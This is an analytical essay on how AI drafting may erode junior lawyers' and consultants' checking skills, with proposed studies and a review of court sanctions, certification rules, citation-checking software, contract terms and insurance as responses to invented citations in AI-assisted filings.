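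AI can already answer students' questions well. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer three times out of four. They flagged 3.5 percent of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues' answers (Stanford University, 2026). The study did not measure how much students learned from the answers, and students may remember little of even an excellent answer.

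The design of the AI seems to affect learning. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a learning environment that includes practice scenarios for the bar examination, the test for becoming a lawyer. People who used it learned more in the session than people with a plain AI assistant. The average user's gain would be expected to exceed that of about 71 percent of the plain assistant's users. But the margin of error ranges from a slight advantage to a very large one, and the researchers measured the gain immediately. The environment did not clearly produce more learning than an AI set up to teach, so much of the benefit may come from having the AI teach instead of simply answer.

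AI could also expose juniors to more varied work. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9 percent described work that had previously been beyond them. A second-year associate might likewise attempt a tax question that used to go to a specialist. This helps with training only if the associate understands the result; otherwise, it produces more drafts that the associate can't check.

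Two people can produce equally good work with AI and differ greatly in skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, on a website that doesn't prevent AI use and in supervised contests that ban it. Yao concludes that the patterns fit a split between programmers who use AI to support their practice and those who use it instead of practising, and that the supervised contests admit the first group and exclude the second. The data are observational, but it is sensible to infer that a partner who sees only AI-assisted drafts can't tell which kind of junior wrote them, and that an occasional test without AI would help.

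Other industries preserve skills through practice. Yu and Moon mention that American aviation regulators urge airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and that nuclear plant operators must train regularly in simulators. A law firm could ask each associate to write four drafts a year without AI. If a draft takes ten hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI and a check, the extra 22 hours would cost the firm $6,600 per associate at $300 an hour if no client paid for them. That is much less than a partner's teaching time costs, but nobody has shown that four drafts a year would be enough to preserve the skill.

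### Teaching people to check

Juniors may not need to write many drafts if firms teach them to check directly. In the 400 hours it takes to write forty motions at ten hours each, a junior could check a hundred AI drafts at four hours each. If half of those drafts contained a planted error and the firm gave immediate feedback, the junior would have practised on at least fifty errors.

Training juniors with a set of flawed drafts would address a complaint from Yu and Moon's interviews. One of the younger participants had seen only good examples from AI and didn't know what bad ones looked like. A senior engineer said that knowing how work should not be done is what makes someone a senior. People who draft by hand learn this slowly, from their own mistakes. The flawed drafts could teach it faster and would include mistakes that the junior might never have made.

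Direct training probably works best for errors that are visible in the text. A junior can learn to look up a citation or compare a quotation with its source without having written a brief. But someone who has never done a thorough search may not suspect that a precedent is missing. Firms could therefore teach citation checking directly and still give juniors some research to do from scratch.

The effect of a loss of skill depends on how good the checking was before. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those errors. Then 1 percent of released drafts are faulty. If the reviewer's catch rate fell by about a fifth, as the Polish doctors' detection rate did, it would be 71 percent, and 2.9 percent of released drafts would be faulty. Better AI could offset this by cutting the share of faulty drafts from 10 percent to about 3.4 percent. That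 much improvement is quite plausible in the time it takes to train a partner, so reviewers could become less skilled while clients receive fewer errors. But if the remaining errors are also harder to spot, AI would have to improve by more than that.

### Following juniors for years

No study has followed juniors at professional firms for several years and tested how well they find errors in AI drafts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the wider problem that experiments can measure whether people learn, but not on the scale at which people now use AI, while usage records cover that scale but don't show what anyone learned. Schwarcz also says there are no data on long-term skill development, the area where he sees the biggest risk.

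Several firms could run such a study together. They would randomly assign new associates either to use AI from the start or to write most of their drafts without it for the first year. Every year, both groups would spend half a day reviewing drafts with invented citations, misread cases and missing precedents, without using AI. A second test with AI available would show whether any difference between the groups remains when they have their usual tools.

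The study would need about 64 people in each group at the end to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is somewhat smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin found. If a fifth of the associates left each year for three years, each group would have to start with about 125. Those who left might differ from those who stayed, so the researchers would need to test people as they leave. Some associates in the handwritten group would probably secretly use AI, especially if their colleagues were finishing sooner.

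At $300 an hour, half a day of 250 associates' time would cost about $300,000 in the first year, or $30,000 per firm if split evenly among ten. Large firms could afford that, but they might not see enough benefit, because many of the associates will leave to work elsewhere. Schwarcz, who admits to being a little cynical, says that many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development.

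Firms that won't randomise could still give the test every year, starting now. Many new recruits used AI throughout law school, and there may soon be too few who learned to research and write without it to form a comparison group.

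## Changes made by courts, regulators, clients and firms

Courts, clients and firms began to respond to unchecked AI drafts before anyone knew how AI would affect juniors' skills. Each of their measures changes a term in the checking inequality by making checking cheaper, errors more likely to be caught, or the consequences of a caught error more severe. The best-documented measures come from American courts, which have mainly increased the penalties for errors that are caught.

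### Larger penalties

In April 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York wrote that sanctions for invented citations tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law. Some later penalties were much larger. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits in the table are federal appeals courts.

| Case | Court | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette* | Oregon, federal | December 2025 | About $110,000 in fines and legal fees |
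| *Fletcher* | Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Flycatcher* | New York, federal | February 2026 | Judge ended the case |
| *Whiting* | Sixth Circuit | March 2026 | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees and double its costs |
| *Withers* | Mississippi, federal | June 2026 | $1,000 to $3,500 for each of four lawyers, all removed from the case |

These cases made the news, so they may not be typical.

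Oregon's state appeals court sets fines of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026). The federal judge in *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery, applied these rates to 15 citations and eight quotations, for a fine of $15,500. ABA Journal reports a total of $110,000 in fines and fees, so most of that was probably the other side's legal fees.

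ComplexDiscovery suggests that firms compare the cost of checking an AI draft with the fines they would face if every citation and quotation in it were invented. This greatly exaggerates the risk. For a brief with 30 citations, the fines would come to $15,000. But at the 6.6 percent rate of invention that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, about two citations would be invented, and the fines would be about $1,000 if the court found both.

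At $300 an hour, checking whether each case supports the argument would cost $1,500 at ten minutes per case, while checking only whether each exists would cost $150 at one minute per case. The fines alone therefore justify only the quicker check, though legal fees and a damaged reputation could justify the longer one.

Errors already seem to be moving in that direction. Elrod (2026) observes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that AI errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false legal claims in place.

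### Opponents and local counsel

Orders to repay the other side's fees also make errors more likely to be caught, because an opponent who can recover the cost of looking up citations has more reason to do it. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations, Bloomberg Law reports. But collecting the money can be difficult. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who gave his opponents the "runaround" before a judge ordered him to pay them.

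Even so, opponents don't always check citations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides filed briefs that cited invented cases. The judge found them, and all four lawyers learned of the errors in their own briefs from her order. Apparently neither side had looked up the other's citations, or at least neither had reported the invented cases to the court.

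On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had drafted the briefs and a local lawyer had signed them without checking the citations. One of the local lawyers had also let his colleague sign his name to earlier filings he hadn't read. Unlike the Delaware judge who spared a local lawyer, the Mississippi judge fined both local lawyers $1,000 and removed them from the case. Losing the client probably cost them more than the fine. The judge also barred the two drafters from her district for two years and referred all four lawyers to their professional regulators.

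This gives local lawyers a reason to insist on seeing drafts early, so more briefs get a second reader. It may also make local lawyers charge more or turn down urgent work. The clients suffered too, because the judge had cancelled the trial and each side had 60 days to find new lawyers.

Supervising lawyers face similar penalties. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended two lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the immigration case in which unlicensed graduates wrote the arguments.

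### Do sanctions keep lawyers checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that they do. In Cao's model, people check work as long as

ability to tell good work from bad × difference in value between them ≥ cost of checking

Cao expects AI to break this condition in many fields by making poor work harder to recognise. Law is an exception because lawyers who file poor work risk sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation. Cao writes that lawyers now check AI briefs before filing because the consequences of not checking are worse than the effort of checking. The evidence is a 2023 sanctions decision and a 2023 order requiring lawyers to certify their AI use. These show that lawyers face consequences, but not whether lawyers now check AI briefs.

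Judges have been less optimistic. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, set a higher fine partly because smaller ones "have plainly been inadequate", citing the stream of similar cases. Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. Langham (2026) counted 37 American cases in 2024, 524 in 2025, and 668 by late July 2026.

Penalties have also been far from certain. By Langham's figures, about 19 percent of the 2025 cases and 9 percent of the 2026 cases led to a monetary sanction. The figures include people without a lawyer, whom judges may treat more leniently, and some of the 2026 penalties may still have been pending.

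But the number of cases can rise even if lawyers become more careful, because more of them use AI. Entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database were on course to more than double between 2025 and 2026. In surveys cited by Williams, 26 percent of legal professionals used AI in 2025, and about 40 percent of organisations used it in 2026. These measures differ, but they suggest that wider use explains part of the increase. Existing users may also have used AI for more documents.

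Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) adds that the known cases are few compared with all American litigation. Suppose lawyers filed 500,000 AI-assisted documents in the period that produced 361 lawyer cases in 2026. They would have checked about 96 percent of those documents if one in 50 unchecked documents led to a recorded case, but about 78 percent if only one in 300 did. The number of cases is consistent with either rate, so it can't show whether Cao is right.

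Some lawyers have repeated these errors despite knowing that courts punish them, which is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. One of the lawyers in *Withers* apologised to the judge in January 2026 and filed more invented citations in another court two months later. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado judge sanctioned lawyers in July 2025 and again in May 2026, after another citation error that she doubted was human error alone, according to Vaquill. The judge in *Flycatcher* ended the case because the lawyer kept filing false citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

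However, lawyers who learned from being sanctioned don't appear on such a list. A fairer test would take every lawyer sanctioned in 2025, check the citations in a sample of their filings from before and after the sanction, and do the same for similar lawyers who weren't sanctioned. This would be feasible because court filings are mostly public. Sanctions probably make some lawyers check more, but Cao's claim that sanctions keep checking intact goes well beyond the evidence so far.

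### Certificates

A court can also require lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-generated text. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a document to state either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the 13 comments it received argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court agreed. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds lawyers to check their filings and warns that "I used AI" will not excuse an offence.

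*Fletcher* shows the limits of that approach. A lawyer filed a brief in the Fifth Circuit with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first blamed public versions of the cases and admitted using AI only when the court asked directly. Elrod indicated that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

A certificate would have made her answer the question before filing. It might have prompted her to check, and a false answer would have been a lie to the court, which judges punish more heavily than carelessness. But the audit surveys suggest that some people would sign anyway. A rule about AI also becomes harder to apply as more ordinary research software includes AI, because lawyers may not know whether they have used it.

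It seems better to require a certificate for every citation, whatever software produced it. Courts in one southern state now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

ComplexDiscovery reports that more than 300 American judges require some disclosure of AI use, with no two rules identical. The effect would be easier to measure in New York, where each judge can choose whether to adopt the state's model rule. Researchers could compare how the share of citations that are false changed after June 2026 in filings to judges who adopted the rule and in filings to judges who didn't. Lawyers usually can't choose their judge, so the two groups of filings should be fairly similar.

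### Policies, training and software inside firms

In surveys cited by Williams, nearly half of law firm respondents reported having no AI policy, and most had received no training in generative AI. A policy and training don't guarantee that anyone checks AI output. One of the drafters in *Withers* was a partner whose firm had required lawyers to verify its AI software's output since 2025, and most of the legal courses she took that year covered AI. The software was designed for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, but she filed its citations without checking them.

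A second reader may not be enough either. A firm told the District of Arizona that a supervising lawyer reviewed the arguments and citations in every brief, but several citations in one brief were inaccurate or didn't support the points they were cited for. As at Sullivan & Cromwell, the procedure included the right check, but someone either skipped it or missed the errors.

Courts give firms some credit for improving their procedures. An Oregon lawyer would have owed at least $16,500 under the tariff for invented citations and quotations, but the court capped the fine at $10,000 because he had adopted new ways of verifying his work. A Pennsylvania judge ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with other lawyers as a lesson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) cites another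 Oregon case as a sign that firms may avoid sanctions by being honest with the court. Leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors but also reduces the penalty for making them. Leniency makes most sense when the lawyer reports the error before anyone else finds it.

Automated citation checkers reduce the cost of checking. Williams reports that in a test by Liu and colleagues, the system that caught the most planted errors found 83 percent of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed cases.

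Even an imperfect checker could save time. In a brief with 40 citations, four of them bad, software performing at the tested rate would flag about three of the bad ones and at least as many good ones. A lawyer who read only the flagged cases would read seven or more instead of 40, saving up to five and a half hours at ten minutes each. But about one bad citation in six would be missed, probably one that cites a real case for the wrong point. It would be safer to use the software to confirm that cases exist and spend the saved time reading the cases that matter most to the argument.

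Firms could also include the check in a fixed price. A $6,000 fee for a brief, for example, might cover four hours of review by a named lawyer and a record of what that lawyer read. The client needs the record to tell whether the review took place.

Paid training time works more slowly, because it affects how many errors people will catch years from now. PwC's British firm has decided to leave some junior work unautomated. To find out whether this helps, it would have to test how well the juniors who do that work find errors in AI drafts.

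### Contracts and insurance

Contract terms matter more in consulting, where nobody files the report with a court. The Canadian Press reported in March 2026 that Newfoundland and Labrador's contract with Deloitte had no terms about AI, and that the province had overhauled its purchasing after the errors came to light.

A disclosure clause requires a firm to tell the client where it used AI, so errors are more likely to be caught. But a firm can break such a clause, just as Deloitte's Australian team broke the firm's own disclosure policy, and a client without the expertise to check the work may do nothing with the information.

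Refund terms work best while the client still holds some of the money. Australia's employment department could reclaim Deloitte's last instalment, but Newfoundland and Labrador had nothing left to withhold. If the province had held back 10 percent of the C$1.6 million price for a year, Deloitte would have had about C$160,000 at risk. Looking up 400 citations at ten minutes each and C$300 an hour would cost about C$20,000, so checking them would have been financially worthwhile if the chance of losing the C$160,000 was above about 13 percent. The client would also need to define a serious error in advance, because a dispute over a minor one, such as a misspelled name, could cost as much as the money withheld.

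Insurance can weaken the incentive to check. Suppose a firm's policy covers everything above the first $10,000 of a loss. An error that costs the client $60,000 then costs the firm $10,000, plus any increase in its premium. In the earlier example, a $1,200 check on fixed-fee work paid for itself only if the average error cost the firm more than $13,300, so the insured firm might skip the check.

If insurers excluded AI errors from cover, the firm would bear the full loss, but a small firm might be unable to pay, leaving the client with nothing. Requiring firms to record their checks as a condition of cover would preserve the client's protection and reward checking more directly. Insurers would still need to inspect some of those records before a claim, because a firm that expects no errors won't worry much about losing its cover.

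### Audit regulators and measurement

Audit regulators can inspect a firm's working papers, so they don't have to wait for a client or opponent to complain. In 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that the large audit firms were not monitoring how AI affected audit quality. To tell whether a faster audit is also worse, a firm would have to compare the faults its reviewers find in similar audits done with and without AI.

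Williams finds the same gap in law. Ten sets of rules, reports and training materials for New York's lawyers and courts repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that don't exist, and prescribe training, checklists and human review instead. Legal aid organisations, which have little money or technical staff, are even told to establish their own error rates.

Williams argues that lawyers can't decide how much to check without published failure rates for each tool and task. Under the checking inequality, if a serious error causes an average loss of $40,000, a $1,200 check that removes 90 percent of errors pays for itself only when more than about 3.3 percent of drafts contain a serious error. A lawyer who doesn't know whether the rate is 1 or 10 percent can't tell whether the check is worth its cost.

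*Withers* is a weaker example than Williams suggests, because the partner verified none of the software's output. Williams points out that her firm told her to verify it without saying how much, but looking up even one of her four invented cases would have exposed the problem. A failure rate for each state might have discouraged her from using the software in Mississippi at all, but such rates would help careful lawyers more than careless ones.

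For more than a decade, courts have accepted software that sorts documents for lawsuits, because researchers can measure how many of the relevant documents it finds. The set of documents is fixed, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and courts accept that the software will miss some. Williams thinks AI drafting lacks all three advantages because each draft is different, checking one can take as long as writing it, and a single invented case in a brief is unacceptable.

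His conclusion that the usual statistical methods don't apply to a generated document seems too strong. Although a firm can't calculate the chance that one particular brief is wrong, it can estimate how often a tool gets citations wrong across many similar briefs. If lawyers fully checked 300 randomly chosen citations and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below about 1 percent. At ten minutes per citation and $300 an hour, the check would cost $15,000. His objection is strongest for missing precedents, which this check would not detect.

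Even a 1 percent error rate per citation would not justify filing a brief unchecked, because most briefs contain many citations. Published error rates would be more useful for deciding which tools to buy and where to focus limited review time.

The figures would also go out of date whenever the developer changed the model. Williams therefore calls for public tests that are kept up to date, and for software that firms can run on their own confidential documents. Few firms have a reason to pay for figures that their competitors can use for free. Insurers and large clients deal with many firms and would gain from comparing them, so they may be better placed to demand the tests. However, 83 percent of companies' legal leaders in a 2026 survey he cites couldn't measure whether their own AI spending was working.
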